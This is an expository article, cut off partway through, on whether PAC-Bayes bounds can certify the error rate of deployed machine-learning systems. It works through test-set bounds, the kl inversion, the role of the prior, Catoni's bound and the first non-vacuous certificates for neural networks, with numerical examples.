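# Can PAC-Bayes bounds certify the risk of deployed AI systems? The role of the prior

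## What does it mean to certify the risk of a learned model?

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on a machine-learning model's error rate on new data. The limit depends on the model's error on the training data and on the distance between the trained model and a "prior", a starting distribution over models that the developer fixed without looking at those data. The developer can compute both quantities after training. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) explains that the phrase describes a learned rule whose error is, with high probability, close to zero.

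These bounds are useful in practice because they can give a numerical limit on a system's error rate. The developer of an image classifier, or of a filter that screens a chatbot's output for harmful text, wants to state that the system errs on at most a certain percentage of inputs, and to know how likely that statement is to be wrong. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) calls such a limit a risk certificate. A much older kind of certificate needs only a test set and the arithmetic of coin tosses, and it is the natural baseline for judging the newer kind.

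### Risk, samples and confidence

To measure the risk of a filter that sorts messages into harmful and harmless, evaluators first choose a loss, which assigns a number to every pair of prediction and correct answer. The usual choice in classification is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The filter's risk, R, is its expected loss on a new message from a stated distribution. With 0–1 loss, R is the filter's probability of error. The evaluators can't observe R because they don't have the whole distribution, but they can compute the empirical risk, r, which is the average loss on a sample of n labelled messages.

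Getting from r to R requires assuming that the sample is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each example is drawn independently from the distribution to which R refers. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent draws the only unverifiable assumption in his theory and warns that all the results rest on it. His example is rain forecasting, where he accepts independence as a reasonable approximation for well-separated days. Messages within a conversation are also dependent, so 3,000 messages from ten long conversations are not 3,000 independent draws.

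A risk certificate is a number, computed from the sample, that is at least R with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the chance of failure that the evaluators accept, so δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence.

The probability in a certificate refers to the draw of the sample. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each draw their own sample and compute a 95% certificate for the same filter. R is the same for all of them, but on average at most 50 will get a bound below R, because their samples happened to make the filter look better than it is. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, repeats several times that the sample is random and the risk is fixed. The 95% therefore doesn't apply to the next user's message, where the chance of an error is R. Since R is an average over the whole distribution, a user who writes in a rare dialect may see a much higher error rate.

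### The test-set bound

The simplest certificate requires the developers to commit to a filter before anyone draws the test examples. The filter then errs on each test example independently with probability R.

A filter with risk R gets through n examples without an error with probability (1 − R)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nR). If R were larger than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability would be smaller than δ. Evaluators who see no errors can therefore certify, with confidence 1 − δ, that R is at most ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so if they see no errors in 3,000 examples, they can certify that the risk is at most about 0.1%.

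When there are some errors, Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that fits on one line. Alquier derives it in a few steps, here for losses between 0 and 1. For any positive t, the event that R exceeds r by more than s is the same as the event that e^(nt(R − r)) exceeds e^(nts). Markov's inequality caps the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds some level at its mean divided by that level. Hoeffding's lemma puts the mean at no more than e^(nt²/8). The probability is thus at most e^(nt²/8 − nts), which is smallest at t = 4s, where it equals e^(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

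R ≤ r + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For a filter that gets 160 of 800 test messages wrong, r is 20%, the square root is 4.3%, and the certificate is 24.3%. For the filter with no errors in 3,000 messages, the same formula gives 2.2%, more than twenty times the figure from the direct argument, because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how little the outcomes vary when errors are rare.

The repair uses the binary kl divergence, written in lower case, which compares two error rates:

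kl(r‖p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

It is zero when p = r and grows as p moves away. Seldin shows why it is the right yardstick: a coin with error probability p produces an error fraction of exactly r in n tosses with probability at most e^(−n·kl(r‖p)). A large kl means that p is a poor explanation of the observed r. The sharper test-set bound is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, either R is no larger than r or

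kl(r‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

This is a limit on a divergence, but the evaluators want a limit on R. They get it by inverting the kl, which means finding the largest p for which kl(r‖p) stays within the allowance on the right-hand side. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) defines the inverse this way for certificates of neural networks. The inverse has no closed formula, but kl(r‖p) keeps rising as p increases from r, so a binary search finds it quickly. With r = 0.2 and n = 800, the allowance is 0.00374. At p = 0.25 the divergence is 0.0070, which is too large. At 0.225 it is 0.0018, so p can be larger, and at 0.2375 it is 0.0040, which is slightly too large. A few more halvings give p = 0.236, or a certificate of 23.6%. For a test without errors, kl(0‖p) is −ln(1 − p), and the inversion gives the same 0.1% as before.

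The kl version is never worse than Hoeffding's, because kl(r‖p) is always at least 2(p − r)². Its advantage is greatest near r = 0, where the gap between certificate and observed error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. This matters because few people want to certify a system with an error rate as high as 20%.

With 0–1 loss, one can get a slightly tighter bound from the binomial distribution itself by taking the largest error rate p at which the chance of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer is at least δ. For 160 errors in 800, this gives about 22.5%. The kl bound is a relaxation of this exact bound, as Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues explain in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), and Langford calls the exact bound "essentially, perfectly tight". Clopper and Pearson published the two-sided version in 1934, and it is still in use. *Sound Probabilistic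 Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the rate at which a language model produces harmful outputs. In one setting, the sample contained no harmful outputs and the lower end of the interval was zero, so the sample gave only an upper bound on the risk.

Evaluators shouldn't use the mean error plus or minus two standard errors as a confidence interval. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this shortcut for large samples. But if the filter makes no errors in the sample, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the filter is perfect, whether it was tested on 30 messages or 3,000. Langford criticized this practice in 2005. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same criticism for small tests of language models, and in its simulations such intervals contain the true accuracy less often than they should.

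### Why the formula fails on training data

Every step above assumes that the filter is fixed before the sample is drawn. Training breaks this assumption because the training algorithm picks the filter for doing well on that sample.

Seldin illustrates this failure with a university of 2n students, where someone wants to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The candidates are all possible tables from ID numbers to "even" or "odd". One of these tables fits every birthday in a sample of n students, so its empirical risk is zero. But the sample covers at most half of the students, and the table is no better than a guess for the others, so its expected risk is at least one quarter. With n = 3,000, anyone who applied the zero-error formula to this table would certify a risk of at most 0.1%.

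Neural networks can behave like that table. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Standard networks with unchanged training settings still fitted the training set perfectly. With random labels from ten classes, no predictor can get below 90% error on new images, yet the zero-error formula would give 0.006% for 50,000 training images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) contrasts this with training on the real labels, where the same networks reach both low training error and low test error, so training error alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

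If the number of candidates is finite, a certificate can account for selection among them. Suppose the developers fix k filters before they see the sample and then choose whichever does best on it. If the chance of a misleading sample is at most δ/k for each filter, the chance that the sample is misleading about any of them is at most the sum of k such terms, which is δ. This argument, called the union bound, replaces ln(1/δ) in the formulas with ln(k/δ), which adds ln k. The certificate then holds for all k filters at once, and so for the chosen one, however the developers chose it.

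The price grows slowly. These are the 95% certificates for the chosen filter, by inversion of the kl:

| Candidates, k | No errors in 3,000 | 160 errors in 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 23.6% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 25.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.56% | 29.0% |

The same correction applies to a test set once someone uses it to choose between models. Seldin describes a developer who tests a nearest-neighbour classifier, dislikes the result, tests a neural network on the same examples and keeps the network because it scored better. The network's test score is now biased. If both models existed before the developer looked at any test score, the correction is only ln 2, about 0.7. But if a developer designs a twentieth model after seeing the test scores of the other nineteen, the correction can't be calculated this way, because the list of candidates wasn't fixed in advance.

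Hoeffding's formula gives very loose bounds for rich families of models. In the birthday example, k is 2²ⁿ and the formula adds at least 0.83 to an empirical risk of zero, so the bound is true but nearly useless. A network with one million weights, each stored in 16 bits, is one of 2 to the power of 16 million possible networks. Its ln k is about 11 million, and the square root stays above 1 until the sample exceeds 5.5 million examples. Until then the bound is vacuous, which means it is no better than the trivial value, such as an error of at most 100%.

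### What a certificate has to deliver

One response is to always certify the model on a held-out test set. This leaves fewer examples for training, which sometimes matters a great deal. Langford points out that for some natural pairs of algorithm and problem, returning the test examples to the training set would reduce the true error from 0.5 to 0. Foong and colleagues study datasets of 30 to 60 examples, where holding any back does real damage to the model. Self-certified learning, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call it, avoids this loss by using all the available data both to train the predictor and to certify it. PAC-Bayes bounds can make this possible because they penalize distance from the prior instead of the number of candidate predictors. The approach is less attractive where labelled data are plentiful, since setting aside a few thousand examples then does little harm.

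Whichever route a developer takes, a reader of the certificate has to check three things separately. The first is validity, which is whether the conditions of the theorem hold, so that the certified number is at least R with the stated confidence. The 0.1% for the table of birthdays is invalid. The second is tightness, which is how far the number lies above R. A bound of 100% is always valid but gives no information about R. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues concede that certificates won't impress anyone until they come close to the error on a test set.

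That leaves relevance, which is whether R is the risk anyone cares about. R is defined for one distribution, and the messages users send after release may come from another. Evaluators may also not want a statement about a population at all. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy" in its 2026 publication AI 800-3. According to a summary by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy concerns a broader population of similar questions. A risk certificate applies to the population, and it holds only if the questions are drawn from it at random.

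The certified risk also depends on the choice of loss. Seldin considers a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire is 1,500 times as expensive as a false alarm, but the 0–1 loss counts them the same. An alarm that never rings makes no errors in 3,000 nights without a fire, so it receives a valid certificate, at 95% confidence, that its error rate is at most 0.1%.

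## How does a PAC-Bayes bound work?

The union bound gives each of k candidate predictors the same share, δ/k, of the permitted chance of failure. The argument works just as well with unequal shares. Suppose the developers assign every candidate h a weight π(h) before they see the sample, and the weights add up to at most 1. They accept a probability of π(h)δ that the sample misleads them about h, so the probability that it misleads them about any candidate is still at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h at once:

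R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

If the developer chooses h, the bound contains the term ln(1/π(h)) in place of the ln k that the earlier formula used for every candidate. The two terms are equal when every candidate has weight 1/k. With unequal weights, the list of candidates can even be infinite, as Seldin shows with decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions. A full tree of depth d has 2ᵈ leaves. Once the developer has settled the questions, only the label at each leaf is open, so there are 2^(2ᵈ) trees of that depth. Seldin gives all the trees of depth d together a weight of 1/2^(d+1) and divides it equally among them. For a tree of depth 3, ln(1/π(h)) is then 8.3 nats, and with 3,000 examples the tree's certificate at 95% confidence is 4.3 percentage points above its empirical risk. For a tree of depth 10, the term is 717 nats and the gap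 is 35 points.

The weights don't have to express anyone's belief. If they favour poor predictors, the certificate for a good one will be loose but still valid. However, the developers can't adjust the weights after looking at the sample, because Hoeffding's inequality holds only for a failure probability that does not depend on the sample.

### From single predictors to distributions

When the weights of a neural network are treated as real numbers, a continuous distribution gives any exact setting of them probability zero, so the term ln(1/π(h)) is infinite for every network. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by certifying a distribution over predictors, the posterior ρ, and comparing it with a prior distribution π. The certificate applies to the Gibbs predictor, which draws a fresh model from ρ for each prediction. Its risk R(ρ) is the average of R(h) over models drawn from ρ, and its empirical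 risk r(ρ) is the same average of r(h).

The price is now the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler, and written in capitals to distinguish it from the binary kl between two error rates):

KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[ ln( ρ(h) / π(h) ) ]

Here E_ρ is the average over models h drawn from ρ, and for continuous distributions ρ(h) and π(h) are densities. The divergence is zero when ρ equals π and positive otherwise. It is infinite if ρ gives positive probability to models that have zero probability under the prior. If ρ puts all its weight on a single h, the divergence is ln(1/π(h)), the same term that appears in the weighted union bound.

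Spreading the posterior ρ over more models reduces its KL divergence from the prior. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to a million models, and 1,000 of them make equally few errors on the sample. If ρ puts all its weight on one of the 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. If ρ is spread evenly over all 1,000, the divergence falls to ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the empirical risk is the same. Seldin describes this as avoiding selection where the data give no reason to select. He compares older bounds, which depend on the richness of the whole class of predictors, to a buffet where guests pay at the entrance, and PAC-Bayes bounds to one where they pay at the exit for what they took.

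The same idea works for continuous weights. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, considers a posterior that is the prior restricted to the parameter settings that classify the sample exactly as the trained model does. If the prior gives this region probability v, the divergence is ln(1/v). The divergence is therefore small if the trained model's parameters can change a good deal without changing how it classifies the sample.

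For neural networks, both distributions are often Gaussian. Alquier gives the divergence for a prior centred at zero with variance σ² in each of d weights and a posterior centred at m with variance s²:

KL(ρ‖π) = ‖m‖²/2σ² + (d/2)·( s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 )

The first term grows with the distance that training has moved the weights. The second is zero when s = σ and otherwise grows with the number of weights. If the posterior is ten times narrower than the prior, the second term is 1.8 nats per weight, or 1.8 million nats for a network with a million weights.

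### The proof

The bound has to hold for every posterior at once, including those the developers choose after studying the sample. The tool for this is the change-of-measure inequality, which in its general form goes back to Donsker and Varadhan. For any function f that assigns a number to each predictor, and for every ρ:

E_ρ[f(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^f(h)]

To prove it, we split f(h) into ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) and ln(e^f(h)·π(h)/ρ(h)), and average both parts over ρ. The average of the first part is the KL divergence. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the second part is at most the logarithm of the average of e^f(h)·π(h)/ρ(h). The two ρ's cancel inside that average, which leaves at most E_π[e^f(h)]. This step involves no chance, and it bounds the average of f(h) under any posterior by the KL divergence plus the logarithm of an average under the prior.

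The next step is to choose f(h) = n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)), which is large when the sample is misleading about h. For a fixed h, one needs to know how large e^f(h) is on average over samples S. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which first circulated in 2004, proves that for n of at least 8:

E_S[ e^(n·kl(r(h)‖R(h))) ] ≤ 2√n

With 0–1 loss, the unknown risk R cancels out of the average. The probability of exactly j errors in n examples contains the factor Rʲ(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ʲ, and the exponential for that outcome has the same factor in its denominator. This leaves a sum of n + 1 terms that depends only on n. Each term is at most 1, so the sum is at most n + 1, and Stirling's formula for factorials reduces this bound to 2√n. For other losses between 0 and 1, Maurer shows that the average is no larger than for 0–1 loss with the same risk. The argument assumes that the sample is i.i.d.

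Since the moment bound holds for each fixed h, it also holds on average over models drawn from the prior. The prior does not depend on the sample, so one can swap the two averages and take the one over samples last. Let Z be the prior average of e^(n·kl(r(h)‖R(h))). It is a single random number, its mean is at most 2√n, and by Markov's inequality it is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever that is the case, the change-of-measure inequality gives, for every ρ,

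E_ρ[ n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)

The function kl is convex, so the divergence between the average error rates is no larger than the average divergence. Dividing by n gives the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors ρ simultaneously:

kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Z doesn't depend on ρ, so one application of Markov's inequality covers every posterior. The developers can find ρ by gradient descent, by Bayes' rule or by hand. They can also try a hundred posteriors against the same prior and report the best certificate without correcting for the number they tried.

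The prior, however, cannot depend on the sample. If it does, a model drawn from it also depends on the sample, and swapping the averages no longer gives the moment bound. For example, putting the whole prior on Seldin's table of birthdays after seeing the 3,000 birthdays it fits makes the divergence zero. The formula then gives 0.26%, which is as invalid as the 0.1% from the zero-error formula.

### The main forms and a worked example

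Alquier traces this line of work to a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson in 1997. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998, for finite or countable sets of predictors, and a version for general sets in 1999:

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2)·ln n + 8) / (2n − 1) )

John Langford and Matthias Seeger then introduced the kl form. In the version that Maurer improved, the right-hand side had ln(2n/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ) and was divided by n − 1 instead of n. With 10,000 examples, a certificate that used to have a failure probability of 1 in 100 now has one of less than 1 in 10,000. Maurer also asks whether the sample size has to appear in the logarithm. For 0–1 loss, the average in the moment bound is at least √n, so removing the term would take a completely different proof. Bounds without it exist, but they multiply the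 KL divergence by a constant greater than 1, which outweighs the saving when the divergence is large.

Suppose a posterior over image classifiers has an empirical risk of 3% on n = 60,000 examples and a KL divergence of 5,000 nats from the prior, and δ is 0.05. The term ln(2√n/δ) is 9.2, so the right-hand side of the kl bound is 5,009.2/60,000, or 0.0835.

The quick way to a certificate is Pinsker's inequality, by which kl(r‖p) is at least 2(p − r)². It gives the square-root form:

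R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

The root is 0.204, and the certificate is 23.4%. McAllester's 1999 bound gives 23.5%, and inverting the kl gives 15.4%. In this example, better logarithmic terms lower the certificate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while inverting the kl lowers it by eight points.

Nearly all of the distance between 3% and 15.4% is due to the KL divergence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% adds only 11 nats to the 5,009, and the certificate still rounds to 15.4%. Changing the divergence has a very different effect:

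| KL divergence, nats | Square-root form | kl inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 500 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| 5,000 | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| 50,000 | 67.6% | 62.6% |

In the row for zero, the developers keep the prior as their posterior and learn nothing from the sample. The bound is then close to an ordinary test-set bound.

### Catoni's bound and the Gibbs posterior

Other choices of f in the same proof lead to other bounds. Take f(h) = λ(R(h) − r(h)), with a positive number λ fixed in advance. Hoeffding's lemma caps the average of e^f(h) over samples at e^(λ²/8n), and the remaining steps give a bound that Catoni published in the early 2000s:

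R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/8n

Catoni's monograph has a sharper version, which replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the exact moment for 0–1 losses:

R(ρ) ≤ ( 1 − e^(−(λ·r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n) ) / ( 1 − e^(−λ/n) )

Neither version contains the term ln(2√n), but both need a value for λ. According to Alquier, Germain, Lacasse, Laviolette and Marchand replaced kl with a general convex function and obtained both the kl bound and Catoni's sharper one as special cases. Foong and colleagues then investigated whether some other function would do better. None seems to improve on the kl form on average by more than the ln(2√n) term.

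The attraction of Catoni's bound is that one can write down the best posterior. For fixed λ, both versions are smallest when r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ is smallest. Putting f(h) = −λ·r(h) into the change-of-measure inequality and rearranging gives

r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ ≥ −(1/λ)·ln E_π[e^(−λ·r(h))]

The right-hand side is a floor that doesn't depend on ρ. A posterior reaches it when Jensen's inequality loses nothing, which happens when e^f(h)·π(h)/ρ(h) is the same number for every h. That condition determines the posterior:

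ρ(h) = π(h)·e^(−λ·r(h)) / E_π[e^(−λ·r(h))]

The Gibbs posterior starts from the prior and multiplies a model's weight by e^(−λ/n) for every error the model makes on the sample. Catoni calls λ an inverse temperature, a term from statistical mechanics. The posterior stays near the prior when λ is small and concentrates on the models with the fewest errors as λ grows. In *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) note that this resembles Bayes' rule, with the negative of the risk in place of the log-likelihood.

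They also give a small example with two classifiers of equal prior weight (their λ is the inverse of the one used here). On 500 examples, one classifier makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. At λ = 100, the Gibbs posterior puts practically all its weight on the first classifier, so its KL divergence from the prior is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With δ = 0.05, the simple form of the bound is (0.69 + 3.0)/100 + 100/4,000, which is 6.2%. The prior's own empirical risk is 25%, so learning has greatly improved the certificate. This was possible because half of the prior's weight was already on a good classifier. A later section discusses how much weight a useful certificate requires in general.

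For a neural network, the denominator of the Gibbs posterior is an average over all possible weight settings, which nobody can compute exactly. Developers therefore often restrict ρ to a simpler family, such as Gaussians, and minimize the bound over its mean and variance. The certificate is still valid because the theorem covers every posterior, but it may be larger than the floor.

### When λ may depend on the data

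The choice of λ matters a lot. In the example with 60,000 images, Catoni's sharper bound gives 87% at λ = n/10, 17.0% at λ = n and 32% at λ = 10n. The best value, about 1.8n, gives a certificate of 15.4%, the same as the kl inversion.

The developers can't use this best value of λ, because it depends on r(ρ) and KL(ρ‖π), which they know only after training. In Catoni's proof, the random number in Markov's inequality is different for each λ, so each λ has its own set of misleading samples. Picking λ afterwards is therefore another case of selection, which a union bound can account for. Catoni allows the values αᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with some α greater than 1, and gives αᵏ a share of δ equal to δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)). With powers of two, the best choice in the example is 2¹⁷, or 131,072. The union bound adds 5.8 nats, and the certificate is 15.6%, which is 0.2 points higher than with the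 best λ. Almost all of this increase comes from the coarseness of the grid, since 5.8 nats is small compared with 5,000. The added term matters more when the divergence is smaller. Alquier calculates that a grid of all whole numbers up to n adds ln n to the divergence, while a geometric grid adds only about ln ln n.

Sometimes the developers know the best λ in advance. For example, if they choose one of k models with equal prior weight, the divergence is always ln k, so the best λ is √(8n·ln(k/δ)). With this λ, Catoni's simple bound becomes the ordinary union bound.

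There is also a bound that holds for all λ at once. Thiemann, Igel, Wintenberger and Seldin derived it from the kl bound, and here λ lies between 0 and 2:

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ)/(1 − λ/2) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / ( λ(1 − λ/2)n )

The derivation uses only algebraic inequalities that are true for every sample. If the kl bound holds, this one therefore holds for every λ at once, and the developers can choose λ using the data without weakening the guarantee. Even at the best λ it gives 22.3% in the example, so it is a poor choice for the final certificate. It is useful during training because it is much easier to minimize than the kl bound. For a fixed λ the best ρ is again a Gibbs posterior, and for a fixed ρ there is a formula for the best λ. Alternating between these two steps never increases the bound, although it may not reach the overall minimum. The developers can then certify the resulting posterior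 by kl inversion, which is always at least as tight as this bound.

Alquier points out that a bad λ worsens the predictions as well as the bound when the Gibbs posterior also uses it.

### Gibbs predictors and single models

Every certificate in the image example is for a Gibbs predictor, which draws a new model for each prediction and so may give two different answers to the same input. Its risk is an average over models. A certificate of 15.4% could hold if every model in the posterior erred on 15.4% of inputs, or if 15.4% of the posterior's weight lay on models that are always wrong and the rest on models that are always right. Developers who want to release one fixed model therefore need a further argument to certify its risk.

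If the set of models is countable, developers can put the whole posterior on one model h. The divergence is then ln(1/π(h)), and the kl bound becomes a sharper version of the weighted union bound, apart from the √n term. On a continuous set, the divergence of such a point mass is infinite. But a computer stores each weight with a finite number of bits, so the possible networks form a finite set. Developers can then base π(h) on the length of a compressed description of the network.

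Another option is to draw one model from ρ and keep it. Catoni proves a bound for this case, with r(h) of the drawn model replacing r(ρ) and ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) replacing the KL divergence. This logarithm varies from draw to draw, but its average over ρ is the KL divergence. The probability 1 − δ is now taken over both the sample and the draw. The guarantee is narrower than before because it applies to only one rule for turning samples into posteriors and one draw. If the developers draw ten models and keep the one with the best certificate, they have to compute each certificate with δ/10.

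They can also let all the models vote, with weights given by ρ, which produces a single deterministic predictor. When the vote is wrong, models with at least half of the weight must be wrong, so by Markov's inequality the risk of the vote is at most 2R(ρ), or 30.8% in the example. This limit does not account for the main reason for voting, that the errors of different models can cancel out. Seldin therefore also considers the probability that two models drawn independently from ρ both err on the same input. The risk of the vote is at most four times that probability. If the models in the example erred independently, two of them would both be wrong on 2.4% of inputs, and the vote would err on at most 9.5%. If they always erred together, the limit would be 62%, twice the simpler limit.

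## How were the first useful bounds for neural networks obtained?

Almost twenty years passed between McAllester's first PAC-Bayes bounds and the first non-vacuous one for a neural network with more weights than training examples. Older bounds for such networks depended on the number or size of the weights, and they usually exceeded 100%.

### Why counting parameters fails

As the first section showed, a union bound over all possible settings of a million weights is vacuous unless there are millions of examples. A more refined approach counts the ways a family of classifiers can label a set of inputs. The family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that it can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that the VC dimension of a neural network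 is typically at least the number of weights, so the resulting bounds are vacuous unless there are at least as many examples as weights. Their example is MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A first layer with only 72 hidden units has 56,448 weights, more than the 55,000 images in their training set.

A better count would not help much, because the same networks can fit random labels. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the sample size and the training error is the same for a network that fits the true labels perfectly and one that fits random labels perfectly. With two classes, the network trained on random labels errs on half of all new images, so a valid bound can't be below 50% for either network. A useful bound therefore has to depend on some property of the trained weights that differs between the two.

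Dziugaite and Roy tested a bound based on the size of the weights, measured by the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each route from an input to the output and adds up the products. In ordinary training, the bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. A heavy penalty on the path norm brought the bound below 100%, but not below the 50% error rate of random guessing, and raised the training error to between 20% and 30%.

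### An early attempt with two hidden units

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana instead based their bound on how much noise the trained weights can tolerate. The more noise the weights tolerate, the wider the posterior can be and the smaller its KL divergence from a broad prior.

They trained a small network and then measured, for each weight separately, how much Gaussian noise lowered the training accuracy by a fixed target of 1% or 5%. Adding noise to all the weights at once lowered accuracy further, so they scaled the noise down by a common factor until the total drop matched the target. Their prior was a Gaussian centred at zero. They chose its variance from a grid after training and accounted for the choice with a union bound.

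Langford and Caruana trained networks with two hidden units on 100 examples of a synthetic problem and on 200 examples from ADULT, a public dataset. The certificates for the noisy networks were non-vacuous and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best earlier bound for the networks without noise. The noise also did less harm than expected, typically raising the error on new ADULT data by about half a percentage point when the target for the training data was one point.

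Dziugaite and Roy explain that this procedure does not work for large networks. Changing most weights in a large network one at a time has almost no effect on the training error, so these tests reveal little about how much noise can be added to all the weights at once without raising the error much.

### Minimizing the bound by gradient descent

Dziugaite and Roy therefore adjusted the noise on all the weights together, using gradient descent on the bound. Their task was a two-class version of MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. They used fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers and between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights. Ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, brought the training error to 0.2% or less.

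They then placed a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights, with a separate mean and variance for every weight, and adjusted these to make the bound smaller. The gradient of the 0–1 loss is zero almost everywhere, so they replaced it with the logistic loss, which is a smooth upper bound on it. They also used the square-root form of the bound in place of the kl inversion. At each of 200,000 steps, they drew one noisy network from the posterior to estimate the gradient. The KL term moves the means and variances towards those of the prior, while the loss term limits this movement wherever more noise would worsen the predictions.

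The prior was also a Gaussian, with the same variance σ² for every weight. Langford and Caruana had centred theirs at zero, but Dziugaite and Roy centred it at the random weights from which training started. This is legitimate because those weights came from a random-number generator and not from the data. It also makes the bounds much better, because many weight settings compute the same function. For example, reordering the 600 units of a hidden layer doesn't change the function, so every network with such a layer has 600! equivalent copies. A prior centred at zero gives all the copies the same density, while the posterior surrounds only one of them. The KL divergence may then include up to ln(600!), or about 3,240 nats, for singling out one of many copies that make the same predictions. Removing this penalty exactly seems intractable. Centring the prior at the starting weights avoids part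 of it, because those weights are already closer to some copies than to others and training is unlikely to reverse this.

Dziugaite and Roy also needed a value for σ², and the best one depends on the trained network. They allowed the values 0.1·e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gave the j-th value a share of δ equal to 6δ/(π²j²). These shares add up to δ, and the union bound adds 2 ln j + 0.5 nats to the KL divergence. At e⁻⁶, the variance from which the optimization started, j is about 370 and this term is 12 nats. They treated σ² as continuous during the optimization and then rounded it to one of the allowed values.

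Finally, they computed the certificate by kl inversion, which requires the empirical risk of the Gibbs predictor. This risk is an average over infinitely many noisy networks, so they estimated it by drawing 150,000 networks from the posterior and averaging their training errors. They used a kl bound to allow for the error of this estimate, which added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The estimate had a failure probability of 0.01, and δ was 0.025, so the certificates hold with 96.5% confidence.

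These are the results for the network with the best certificate, the one with the worst, and a control with random labels:

| | One layer of 600 units | Two layers of 1,200 units | One layer of 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Trained network, training error | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Trained network, test error | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Noisy network, training error | 2.8% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
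| Noisy network, test error | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence, nats | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Certificate for the noisy network | 16.1% | 22.3% | vacuous |

For the smaller network, the KL divergence and the logarithmic terms total about 5,170 nats, or 0.094 per training image. With an empirical risk of 2.8%, inverting the kl gives a risk bound of 16.1%, compared with 24.5% from the square-root form. The divergence is only 0.011 nats per weight, so most weights must be almost as uncertain under the posterior as under the prior. With random labels, the divergence is about forty times as large, and the square-root term alone is 135%. The bound therefore distinguishes the network trained on true labels from the one trained on random labels, which a bound based on the number of parameters can't do.

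The certificates are still loose. The noisy network misclassifies 3.4% of the test images, about a fifth of its certified bound of 16.1%. A test-set bound computed from the 10,000 test images would have been about 2.3% for the original network. Dziugaite and Roy wanted to explain why networks generalize at all, and a bound well below 50% was enough for that.

The certificates also apply only to the noisy networks, because the theorem bounds the average risk over the posterior. It does not bound the risk of the original network, even though the weights found by SGD lie closer to the centre of the posterior than a typical draw does.

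### A prior that favours short descriptions

In a second approach, the developers base each model's prior weight on the length of its description. They fix a file format and a decoder before they see the data. They then give each model whose file is L bits long a prior weight of m(L)·2⁻ᴸ, where the numbers m(L) are non-negative and add up to 1 over all lengths. There are at most 2ᴸ files of length L, so their total weight is at most m(L), and the weights across all lengths add up to at most 1.

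If the posterior consists of a single model h with a file of L bits, the KL divergence is at most

KL(ρ‖π) ≤ L·ln 2 − ln m(L)

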